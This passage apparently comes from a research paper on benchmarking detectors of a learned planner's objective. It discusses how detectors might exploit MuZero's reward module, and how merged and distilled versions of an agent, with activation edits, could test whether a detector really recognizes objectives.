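The most serious objection to this benchmark is that a detector could succeed by finding the reward module instead of recognizing an objective. Removing the module names doesn't prevent this, because MuZero's search program always takes the predicted reward from the same output, and anyone who can trace that output can find the reward model. A detector that relied on this would be useless on a learned planner with no such output.

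One reply is to merge the parts into one larger network. An experimenter can put the reward model, value model and world model side by side in its layers, build the search into further layers, and shuffle the units. The merged network computes exactly what the original agent did, so the learned reward is still known. But weights between units from different parts start at zero and remain zero after shuffling, so a detector could use the pattern of zeros to reconstruct the modules. Further training would blur the pattern, but it could also change the objective, which the experimenter would then have to measure again.

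Zhou and colleagues distilled their planner into an ordinary network by training it to copy the actions the planner chose. This network has no separate world model or scoring function and does no built-in search, but it performed almost as well as the planner. Across six walking and running tasks, it scored 65.08 on average, compared with 65.98 for the planner and 41.92 for a similar network that copied the recorded actions.

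Distillation also makes the ground truth less certain, because a student network that copies a planner's actions may not have copied its objective, or may have no internal objective at all. In the training rooms of the gridworld, a student could match a six-move planner perfectly by heading for the right edge, although the planner was looking for red. Training the student in rooms that separate the door, the color and the position would rule this out for those rooms. If the student and the planner still made the same choices in new rooms, the planner's objective would be a good predictor of the student's behavior, but this would not prove how the student works.

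The distilled student also has no reward model left to replace. One substitute is to distill two planners that differ only in their reward models, then test whether the detector can tell which student came from which planner. The comparison method of Nuti and colleagues could be adapted to such a pair. Another is to edit the student's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used directions found by probes to write worse plans into a Sokoban network with no labelled planner, and the network carried them out. Those edits changed the network's plans but not its objective. To test a claimed objective, an edit would have to redirect the student consistently across many rooms. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) applies a similar standard by checking whether stronger edits produce a steadily stronger preference for the action that the decoded value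 favors.

A benchmark could give each detector the same agent in its original, merged and distilled forms. If a detector scored much worse on the merged form than on the original, that would suggest it had relied on the modules. A sharp drop after distillation would be harder to interpret, because the detector might have missed the distilled agent's objective or the agent might not have one.
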